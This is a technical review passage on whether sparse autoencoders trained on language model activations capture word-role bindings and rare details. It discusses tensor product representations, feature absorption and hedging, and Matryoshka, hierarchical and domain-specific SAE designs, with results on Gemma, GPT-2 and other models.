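McCoy and colleagues doubt that language models store every pairing of word and role separately, since they would have to learn a huge number of them. They propose that models build the pairings from reusable parts, using a scheme from 1990 called a tensor product representation. Each word has a vector *f* and each role has a vector *r*. Multiplying every number in one by every number in the other gives a grid of numbers for the pair, and the grids add up:

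$$T = f_{Leeds} \otimes r_{old} + f_{Hull} \otimes r_{new}$$

Take two-number vectors, with (1, 0) for both Leeds and the old location, and (0, 1) for both Hull and the new one. The two versions of the sentence then give

$$\text{Leeds to Hull: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{Hull to Leeds: } \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the first grid by the vector for the new location returns (0, 1), which is Hull. The same operation on the second grid returns Leeds. The scheme needs only *W* + *R* vectors, and it can represent a city in a role it has never occupied.

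To test whether real models do something like this, McCoy and colleagues took sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", built from 80 occupations and 16 verbs, and recorded the activation at the full stop in seven language models, including Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 8B. They then trained a small network to rebuild each sentence from that activation alone. The network made no errors for any model at any layer they tried, so the activation does record who helped whom. On sentences with more varied grammar, it usually rebuilt more than half word for word.

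They then replaced the activations with tensor-product approximations, and the small network still rebuilt all the simple sentences correctly. The approximations also worked well above chance for pairings they had not been fitted to, such as a word that had appeared in the fitting data but never as the subject. This is good evidence that the network uses reusable parts, because if it stored each pairing separately, the fitted pairings would give no basis for predicting new ones.

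The roles may reflect word position more than grammar. On the more varied sentences, a word's position counted from both ends fitted the activations better than its grammatical role did. For Maria's sentence, the vector at the full stop might therefore record that "Hull" came last, and a later layer would have to compute that the last city is the destination.

McCoy and colleagues also edited the roles in the activations of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they moved "polite" from the object to the subject, and the model responded as if the economists had been polite. When the task was to change a sentence's tense, such edits worked 98% of the time. The edits had to change the activations at several tokens, because editing only the moved word's token worked much less well. Reading an SAE's features at one token may therefore show only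 part of the relation.

### Why similar things are easy to mix up

The tensor-product account also suggests when an SAE is likely to lose a relation. If *T* and *T*′ are the grids for the two directions of travel, then

$$T - T' = (f_{Leeds} - f_{Hull}) \otimes (r_{old} - r_{new})$$

The size of this difference is the distance between the two city vectors times the distance between the two role vectors, so swapping two cities with similar vectors changes little.

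Suppose all the vectors have length 1, the two role vectors are perpendicular, and an SAE records both cities but not their roles. Its reconstruction must then be the same for both sentences, and the best one is the midpoint between their grids. If the city vectors are also perpendicular, the midpoint misses half of the grid's squared length. If their cosine similarity is 0.9, it misses only 5%. Real activations stretch and rotate the grid, which would change these figures. Training therefore rewards an SAE least for recording roles when the two candidates are similar, and the people and places that readers most need to tell apart are often similar.

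### Good reconstructions, weaker features

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested SAEs on sentences of this kind. Their sentences all follow the pattern "the actor will see the chef" and use 77 occupations and five verbs. That gives 159 correct features, one for each occupation as subject, each occupation as object, and each verb.

They trained ordinary TopK SAEs and supervised SAEs, which had an extra loss pushing each feature towards one of the 159 concepts. Feature quality is the probability that a concept's feature activates more strongly on a sentence with the concept than on one without it.

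| Model | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, supervised | Feature quality, TopK | Feature quality, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.98 | 0.97 | 73% | 99.99% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.99 | 0.99 | 93% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.98 | 0.96 | 81% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.97 | 1.00 | 94% | 99.8% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 94% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.99 | 0.99 | 98% | 99% |

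The first three models embed whole texts. The last three are language models, and Zhang and McCoy took their activations at the full stop. On ModernBERT, the TopK SAE reconstructed the activations slightly better than the supervised SAE, but its features matched the words and roles far less well.

The TopK scores for the language models allow many mistakes, even though they look high. At 94%, if the actor is the subject of one sentence and someone else is the subject of 76 others, on average four or five of those 76 will activate the "actor as subject" feature more strongly than the first sentence does. The task was also about as easy as possible, with 159 concepts, one sentence pattern, and SAEs that never had to represent anything else. A lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the code lost information about the roles, because several features together might still identify them.

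Zhang and McCoy also built SAEs by calculating one feature for each word in each role from a fitted tensor-product model, instead of training the SAEs directly. These SAEs explained 96% of the variance on average, with feature quality between 95% and 100%. A dictionary with a separate feature for each word-role pair can therefore describe activations well even if the model builds those activations from shared parts. The dictionary would not show that structure, because only the wording of the labels connects "actor as subject" with "actor as object".

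### The earlier test with two names

Researchers had studied a simpler version of the question in GPT-2 Small using the indirect object identification task, in which the model has to continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is Mary, and finding it requires distinguishing the giver from the recipient.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, first made a supervised dictionary for the task. Its feature for Mary as the recipient is the average activation over prompts where she is the recipient, minus the average over all prompts:

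$$u_{recipient=Mary} = E[a \mid recipient=Mary] - E[a]$$

They computed a separate feature for Mary as the giver, and two more for the order of the names, one for each order. Adding the three features that apply to a prompt to the overall average activation approximates the prompt's activation well.

They then tried to change one fact, such as the recipient's name, by removing one SAE feature and adding another. An edit succeeded if the model predicted the same next word as it did with the real activation from a prompt containing the new name. The original ReLU SAEs did much worse than the supervised features, but Gated SAEs (another variant) and especially TopK SAEs were competitive.

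These better SAEs were trained only on prompts from the task. ReLU SAEs trained on general web text, which is closer to how people use SAEs, did worse than ReLU SAEs trained on the task. The newer types also did best when the researchers could choose whichever features worked for each edit, whether or not those features matched a name in a role. So the result shows that SAEs can separate the two people well enough to control the model, but it is weaker evidence that a person could read the roles from the features.

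Makelov and colleagues also had to rule out a trivial solution. An SAE with one feature for every combination of recipient, giver and order could pass their test by replacing the whole activation, so they measured how much of the activation each edit removed. Such an SAE would need about 100,000 features, which implies a little over 200 names. With that many names, an SAE with a separate feature for each name in each role would need only about 450.

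### Letting features multiply

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, changed the decoder instead. Their example is "Starbucks", which an ordinary SAE must represent either with its own feature or as "star" plus "coffee", and the second option looks the same as a text that mentions stars and coffee separately. PolySAE keeps the usual encoder but adds terms for pairs and triples of features:

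$$\hat{x} = b + Az + \lambda_2 B(z \otimes z) + \lambda_3 \Gamma(z \otimes z \otimes z)$$

Here *z* is the feature code. The matrix *B* gives each pair of features its own direction, which the decoder scales by the product of their strengths, and Γ does the same for triples. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, so PolySAE computes the interactions in a small number of shared dimensions, typically 64. On GPT-2 Small, the interaction terms add about 3% to the SAE's parameters.

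Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAEs and ordinary SAEs on four models and tested how well the best single feature could classify texts. PolySAEs scored about 8 F1 points higher on average, with similar reconstruction error. The gains on Gemma 2 2B were smaller, at 0.7 points for TopK, 4.6 for BatchTopK and 4.7 for Matryoshka SAEs. The tasks were to classify professions, news subjects and languages, so they don't test whether features record who did what to whom.

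To interpret the interactions, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rate 70,000 feature pairs from GPT-2 Small on how well the contexts where both features were active matched a combination of their two concepts. It scored 8,550 pairs (12%) above 0.9. How meaningful that share is depends on how often GPT-4o-mini would score random pairs that highly. The strength of an interaction had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often the two features occurred together, which suggests that the interactions reflect more than common word pairs.

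PolySAE's extra terms don't solve the binding problem by themselves. If features for "Leeds", "Hull", "old location" and "new location" are all active at the full stop, every pair has a nonzero product, including both "Leeds" with "new location" and "Hull" with "new location". The decoder's only input is the code, so if both directions of travel produce the same code, they also produce the same reconstruction. Interaction terms could still help indirectly by changing which features the encoder learns, but classification tasks can't show whether they do.

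### What one extra adjective does

Relations would be easier to read from feature codes if adding a detail to the text added features without changing the others. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this by placing phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel" in the sentence "This is a …". Because a yellow shovel is still a shovel, the features active at the noun should mostly stay active when "yellow" is added.

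In artificial data made from known directions, sufficiently wide SAEs gave two concepts together features that closely matched the combined features for each one alone. This did not hold in language models. When up to five adjectives were added to each of 200 nouns, typically 20% to 60% of the noun's original features switched off, and the share grew with each added adjective. The experiments covered Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B.

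Some of this loss is harmless. For example, a feature for "noun straight after *a*" should switch off when "yellow" comes between the two words. The measure also counts a barely active feature as much as the strongest one. In Gemma 3 270M, up to about 60% of the lost features in the middle layers had been active earlier in the model's processing, usually on the noun. Most of those had a score near zero at the noun when they disappeared, so the adjective had not pushed their scores far below zero. Feature absorption doesn't seem to be the main cause, because Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce it, showed the same general pattern as other types.

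This instability makes a change in the code hard to interpret. Swapping Leeds and Hull might change a third of the features at the full stop, but so might adding "routine" before "appointment". We could conclude that an SAE records the destination only if the same features changed in the same way when the cities were swapped in many sentences, and did not change when an edit kept the destination the same.

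### Do the features' effects add up?

Features combine more predictably when the text stays fixed. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) removed random subsets of the 16 strongest features on one token of a prompt and measured the effect on the model's output. They tested six behaviors in each of Gemma 3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For one behavior, indirect object identification, they measured how strongly the model preferred the recipient's name to the giver's.

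For each prompt they fitted a formula to the effects of some subsets and used it to predict the others:

$$g(S) \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i + \sum_{i<j \in S} \theta_{ij}$$

Here *S* is the set of features left in place. The first sum covers each feature's independent effect, and the second covers interactions between pairs. At the main layer tested in each model, independent effects typically left only 1.5% to 8% of the variation unexplained. For indirect object identification, the unexplained share was 1.5% in Mistral and about 4% in the other two models.

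Adding pairs of directions raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual effects from 0.978 to 0.996, and the correlation improved in all 18 combinations of model and behavior. When Ma and colleagues rotated the 16 directions within the space they spanned, the directions' independent effects explained less in every case, so the SAE's choice of directions matters.

Effects were less additive at earlier layers, where independent effects left 13% to 23% of the variation in the two-name task unexplained. Effects were also harder to predict when Llama was steered by adding feature directions to its activations. Across 1,024 combinations of 16 directions, the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy on exam questions was 0.587 using independent effects and 0.779 when pairs were included.

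This is encouraging for anyone who wants to control a model with several features at once, but it doesn't show that any of the 16 features represents Mary as the recipient. Ma and colleagues also left the rest of the activation in place, including the SAE's reconstruction error, so the model could have kept track of the two people using information the features didn't capture.

### The gap on Gemma 2

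Of these studies, only *PolySAE* includes Gemma 2, and only for classifying texts. The clearest comparison of SAE features with known words and roles uses a tiny set of artificial sentences, and the two-name editing test uses GPT-2 Small. Nobody appears to have tested whether the Gemma Scope features at a full stop record who did what to whom.

Such a test could use the 80 occupations and 16 verbs from McCoy and colleagues, which can form about 100,000 sentences with two different people. Researchers could train probes to identify the subject from the activation at the full stop, then from the full feature code, then from a few features. Gemma 3 27B would be a good first model to test, because its activations are known to encode the subject and *Gemma Scope 2* provides SAEs for it.

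## Do larger or differently trained dictionaries recover more detail?

An SAE has a fixed number of features, so training tends to use them where they lower the loss most. Suppose a detail appears on a fraction *p* of tokens and shifts the activation by a vector of squared length *m* that the rest of the dictionary can't reconstruct. A feature that captured the detail perfectly would cut the average squared error by *pm*. With an L0 penalty, it would also add λ to the loss each time it fired, so the net gain is

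$$\text{gain} = p\,(m - \lambda)$$

Imagine that a dictionary has room for one more feature and that λ is 10. With invented numbers, two candidates might look like this:

| Candidate | How often it appears (*p*) | Squared length (*m*) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| the phrase "as well as" | 1 token in 100 | 30 | 0.2 |
| the city of Hull | 1 token in 1,000,000 | 1,010 | 0.001 |

When Hull appears, it shifts the activation far more than the common phrase does, but the feature for the common phrase lowers the loss 200 times as much as one for Hull. Both features lower the loss, so a large enough dictionary would have room for both.

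Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, analyze the simplest case, in which every detail is either present or absent and all details have the same size. The best dictionary with *N* features covers only the *N* most common details. If the frequency of the *i*-th most common detail is proportional to *i* to the power −(1 + α), the loss from the missing details is proportional to *N* to the power −α. With α = 0.5, halving that loss takes four times as many features. This is consistent with the experiments on artificial data described earlier, in which most of the SAEs recovered common features and missed rare ones.

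### Sixty percent of London

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic tested the effect of width by training SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model. To check whether an SAE had a feature for a concept, they gave the model a short phrase naming it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five strongest features on the last token. Claude wrote a label for each feature, and a person judged whether any label singled out the concept. "Mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would fail, while "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just pass.

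Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. But even in the largest SAE, the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

Which concepts get a feature depends closely on how often they appear in text. Chemical elements that the training data mentioned often almost always had one, and rarely mentioned elements did not. Templeton and colleagues repeated the comparison for cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category, and larger SAEs consistently reached rarer concepts. In all three SAEs, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature at a frequency slightly below one in *N*, where *N* is the number of live features. The largest SAE had only about 12 million of these, because the other 65% never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. (Some of those may have been very rare rather than dead. A feature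 that fires once in 12 million tokens has a 43% chance of not appearing in such a sample.)

If the same rule held for Gemma Scope, a 16k SAE would typically have features for words that make up at least one token in 16,000, and a 1M SAE for words that make up at least one in a million. These are rough estimates, because the rule comes from a different model and Templeton and colleagues used only single words with few other meanings. A city might get a feature in a wide SAE, but the combination of Maria, Hull and 14 March probably never occurs in the training data, so a dictionary of any size would have to represent it with several features.

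A combination of features may identify something that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. The 60% figure covers only boroughs that had their own correctly labeled feature among the five strongest, so the full feature code may distinguish more of them. A probe trained to identify boroughs from the full code would show whether it does.

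### New features or finer versions of old ones?

A larger dictionary uses some of its extra features to divide up subjects that a smaller one already covers. One feature for San Francisco in the 1M SAE became two in the 4M SAE and eleven in the 34M SAE. The two larger SAEs also had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart nearby in the 1M SAE.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) separated these two effects by moving features from one SAE into another, a technique they call stitching. If a feature from a larger SAE represents something the smaller SAE misses, adding it to the smaller SAE should reduce the reconstruction error. If the smaller SAE already represents the same thing, adding the feature counts it twice and increases the error. In that case, the new feature can instead replace the old ones it overlaps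 with.

Trying every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted the larger SAE's features by how similar each one's direction was to its closest match in the smaller SAE. On GPT-2 Small, features with a similarity below 0.7 usually reduced the smaller SAE's error when added to it. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in one SAE were new compared with an SAE half its size, and adding them all cut the smaller SAE's squared error by almost 10%. When the two SAEs were the same size, 94% of features had a close match, so chance differences between training runs don't explain the new features.

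One of the new features responds to the phrase "make sure". Where it was active, the smaller SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. So the smaller SAE did worse specifically where it lacked a feature, and the same pattern held on average across all 657 new features.

The method also worked on Gemma Scope SAEs with 16k and 32k features, but with a lower similarity threshold of 0.4. Doubling the width reduced the squared error from 1.72 to 1.59 at nearly the same L0. Across eight sizes of GPT-2 SAEs, the first doubling cut the error by 18% and the last by 6%.

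Their second technique was to train a small SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of a large one. It was trained to reconstruct each of 49,152 directions from about four of its 2,304 features. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into parts labeled as scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. Given the labels of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

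This supports the idea that general features can together identify a specific thing, since few famous German scientists have names starting with E. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the remaining 45% could include what makes a feature specific. Picking Einstein out of five random features is also much easier than telling him apart from another physicist of his time.

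### When a specific feature silences a general one

As dictionaries grow, general features often split into narrower ones. This can recover more detail, since eleven features for parts of San Francisco identify a text's subject more precisely than one feature for the whole city. Splitting becomes a problem when a general feature splits only partly and fails to activate on some inputs it should cover.

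In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this using the first letter of a word, which is unambiguous. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts listing words and their first letters, and trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's activation at the word. They then looked for the SAE feature that best matched each probe.

In a 16k SAE at layer 3, one feature seemed to detect words starting with S. It fired on most of them but not on "short", where a feature for that word fired instead. The "short" feature's direction included a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the first feature's. But the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

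To check that the model used the "starts with S" component of the "short" feature's direction, the researchers switched off the feature and measured how far the model's preference for the right letter fell. It fell much more than when they switched off any other feature. When they first removed the component from the direction, switching off the feature no longer had a significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, and the sparsity penalty explains it. If the feature for "short" includes the first letter in its direction, one active feature reconstructs the activation as well as two would, with a smaller sparsity penalty. Absorption also occurred in artificial data whenever one true feature appeared only alongside another, and they proved that it lowers the loss in that setting.

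"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and found it more often in wider and sparser ones. Its count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general feature does not activate at all and one specific feature activates in its place.

In the same way, a feature for "Hull" could stop one for "cities in northern England" from activating. The code would still identify the city, but someone using the general feature to search for northern cities would miss every mention of Hull. This is one plausible reason sensitivity falls as width grows.

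Absorption can also hide details from a person reading the labels. Most readers who see the label "Hull" know which region it is in. But if a feature for an obscure drug had absorbed "dangerous in pregnancy", its label might give only the drug's name, and a reader unfamiliar with the drug would miss the danger.

### Narrow dictionaries blend features instead

Making the dictionary smaller reduces absorption but causes another problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. In the dog and labrador example, an SAE with no labrador feature blended some of the labrador direction into its dog feature. The paper shows that it is enough for two concepts to appear together more or less often than chance would predict, even if neither is a kind of the other. When they appear together less often, the feature for one can include a negative amount of the other.

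| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | sparsity penalty | squared error |
| Which concepts have a feature | both | only one |
| Effect | the general feature has gaps | the feature mixes in part of another concept |
| Worse in | wide SAEs | narrow SAEs |

To measure hedging in a real model, the researchers added 64 new features to each of a set of SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, then continued training. If an old feature had been hedging, its direction should lose the part that a new feature now represented. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, compared with copies of the SAEs trained for the same time without new features, and subtracted the movement expected along random directions.

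Hedging was most severe in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer. It fell sharply as width increased but was still present even at 65,536 features. In one case, the new feature detected links to style sheets in web pages, and the old feature that changed most detected "rel", an attribute used mainly for such links.

Because absorption gets worse with width and hedging gets better, an ordinary SAE has no width that avoids both.

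### Could one common quantity use up the dictionary?

The rule that wider SAEs learn rarer features assumes that each concept needs only one feature. But some quantities vary continuously, and an SAE can keep improving its reconstruction of them by adding features. In GPT-2, for example, SAE features for days of the week reconstruct activations that form a circle.

Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial points around a circle. With more features, each one covered a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling slightly. If real activations contain common shapes of this kind, training might use additional features to divide those shapes more finely instead of learning rare names.

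Suppose the loss on each quantity falls in proportion to *n* to the power −β when *n* features cover it. A small β means that extra tiles keep helping for a long time. If β is larger than α, which measures how quickly frequencies fall off, the number of different things the SAE discovers grows in proportion to its width. If β is smaller, the number discovered, *D*, grows more slowly:

$$D(N) \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

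With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as wide would discover only about five times as many features. In a simulation where just one very common quantity behaved this way, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features.

It is unclear whether this happens in language models. Michaud and colleagues estimate α at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often Gemma Scope features fire, using slopes between −0.57 and −0.74 on a logarithmic plot. But their formula gives a slope of −(1 + α), which would make α negative, so this estimate is hard to rely on. Their estimate of 0.05 for β comes from artificial hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions.

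The researchers also found evidence against this problem. When the artificial points varied in strength as well as position, which the researchers consider more realistic, extra features stopped helping the SAEs after about two per dimension. If Gemma Scope SAEs used many features to cover one quantity, many features should also have near-identical neighbors, but few did at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In some SAEs, 10 to 100 features had a neighbor with a similarity above 0.97, but in the one SAE the researchers examined closely, all those neighbors were dead. Many of the surviving features responded to single digits or letters, which the researchers couldn't explain.

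Tiling could help capture some details. Many narrow features along a circle of dates could distinguish 14 March from 14 June better than two broad ones could. But tiling would leave fewer features for rare names, which would have to share them.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, aim to keep general and specific features side by side. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train one dictionary to reconstruct each activation several times, using more of its features each time:

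$$L = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

Here *x̂ₘ* is the reconstruction from the first *m* features. The full loss also has a term to revive dead features. The main SAEs for Gemma 2 2B had 65,536 features, with nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 features.

Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 features and "short" comes much later. The smallest dictionary doesn't include the "short" feature, so its reconstruction would get worse if "starts with S" didn't fire on that word. Training therefore encourages the general feature to fire even when a specific one also does.

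In a tiny model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 features had one for female words, including names such as "Lily". In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 features, "Lily" had its own feature, and the feature for female words did not fire on it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features also had a feature for "Lily", but its feature for female words still fired on the name.

On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 features active, the two designs compare like this:

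| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

As Bussmann and colleagues increased the dictionary width from 4k to 65k, Matryoshka SAEs improved or stayed stable on most measures, while other designs often got worse. Matryoshka SAEs take about 50% longer to train.

These are large gains for general features, but they may not help with names and numbers. At a fixed L0, each active general feature leaves room for one fewer specific feature. We don't know which details account for the two points of lost variance. On RAVEL, the test of editing facts about cities, the Matryoshka SAEs did no better than BatchTopK ones.

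The inner dictionaries are also narrow, which causes hedging. In their hedging study, Chanin and colleagues tried to balance hedging against absorption by giving the inner reconstructions less weight. Absorption subtracts part of the specific concept from the general feature's encoder and hedging adds part of it, so the right weight can make the two effects cancel. In artificial data with one general and three specific concepts, a weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect result.

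On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers used five nested levels and made each level's weight a fixed multiple of the next larger level's. With a multiple of about 0.75, the SAE did better than both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on feature splitting, sparse probing and a test of removing one concept without affecting others. But higher multiples worked better on a related test, which removes misleading correlations from a classifier, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They also showed that a single weight can't always correct every feature, since some need more balancing than others.

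*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that an SAE with nested dictionaries may still learn different features when retrained or trained at a different sparsity.

### Giving each general feature its own specifics

A Matryoshka SAE still has one flat list of features. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build the hierarchy into the SAE itself. Each general feature has a small SAE attached, with 16 or 64 sub-features, which runs only when the general feature is active. If *K* is the set of active general features, the reconstruction is

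$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in K} \left( z_j d_j + U_j\,\mathrm{SAE}_j(V_j x) \right)$$

The first part is the general feature's strength times its direction, as in a standard SAE. In the second part, *V* projects the activation into a space of four or eight dimensions, the small SAE activates a single sub-feature there, and *U* maps the result back. A feature for dogs could have sub-features for corgis and greyhounds, which the SAE would not have to compute for text unrelated to dogs.

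With 32 general features active and one of 16 sub-features chosen for each, the choice of sub-features can add 32 × 4 = 128 bits to the code. The names, date and cities in Maria's sentence need only about 55 bits. The extra computation is small because most of the attached SAEs are inactive at any time.

The researchers trained these SAEs on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, taken from Wikipedia articles in many languages. The hierarchical SAEs reconstructed activations much better than standard ones with the same number of general features, and had less absorption. Part of the improvement in reconstruction may come from a looser sparsity limit, because the hierarchical SAEs can have up to 64 active units (32 general features plus their sub-features), compared with 32 in the standard SAE.

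Two of Muchane and colleagues' examples concern details. In a passage about television ratings, the standard SAE had a general feature for media ratings but did not represent the agency, Nielsen. The hierarchical SAE's ratings feature had sub-features for specific agencies. In a passage about the creator of the Smurfs, the standard SAE used features for spelling and for parts of artists' names. The hierarchical SAE used a sub-feature for the token "Pey" and a feature for comic books, which together would nearly identify the cartoonist Peyo to a knowledgeable reader. Muchane and colleagues chose these examples, and they acknowledge that some sub-features are hard to interpret and that reconstruction is far from perfect.

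The design is poorly suited to Maria's sentence because each general feature can activate only one sub-feature per token. If "cities in northern England" had sub-features for Leeds and Hull, the code at the full stop could include only one of them. Another general feature would have to represent the second city.

### Changing what counts as rare

One can also change the text the SAE learns from instead of adding features. Suppose a disease appears on one token in ten million in general text and one in ten thousand in medical text. Training only on medical text multiplies *p*, and therefore the gain from a feature for that disease, by a thousand. This should work if the SAE's own training data determine which features it learns. Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether this is true, because their SAE data closely resembled Claude's training data.

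In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, using activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. On medical text, these SAEs explained roughly 15% to 20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs at every sparsity level and preserved more of the model's predictive ability.

Their features were also more specific. Published examples include features for infectious mononucleosis, fractures of the femur, and hair cells in the inner ear, while examples from a Gemma Scope SAE on the same kind of text include features for the word "often", forms of "get", and the articles "a" and "an". The label for "often" predicted its feature's activity with an F1 of 0.98, so a near-perfect label score doesn't show that a feature captures medical detail.

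The error left by the medical SAEs was smaller and harder to predict with a linear map. If the predictable part of the error contains features that an SAE hasn't learned, as Engels and colleagues argued, the medical SAEs missed fewer features.

Some of the advantage may not carry over to other medical text. Training used 49 million of the collection's about 50 million tokens, which leaves little unseen text for a fair test. Most of the collection was exam questions in a uniform format. In the comparison of labels, the medical SAE also had twice as many features as the Gemma Scope one.

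O'Neill and colleagues object that absorption measured on first letters is weak evidence about a specialized field. An SAE could represent first letters perfectly and still confuse two drugs. The objection also applies to the other remedies, because their evidence on absorption comes mainly from the first-letter task. *Tree SAE* (2026), a newer hierarchical design, uses it too.

A drawback of a purely medical SAE is that it has to relearn grammar and other general patterns from much less text. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) avoids this by keeping a general SAE fixed and training a second one on its reconstruction error in the new domain:

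$$\hat{x} = \hat{x}_{general} + \hat{x}_{domain}, \qquad \hat{x}_{domain} \approx x - \hat{x}_{general}$$

The second SAE has no constant offset in its decoder, so it changes the reconstruction only when one of its features fires. Existing features and their labels do not change.

A second SAE trained on the general SAE's errors on text about dogs could recover some details that hedging has blurred. In the dog example, the general SAE adds 0.2 of the labrador direction for every dog, which leaves an error of 0.8 in that direction for each labrador. This error would be common enough in text about dogs for the second SAE to learn a labrador feature. However, the two SAEs together use more active features, so a fair comparison would allow the general SAE the same total number.

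Specialized training helps only with details that recur in the domain. In a hospital's letters, Hull might appear thousands of times and get its own feature. A surname that appears in only one letter would still be rare, so the SAE would have to represent it with features learned from other names.
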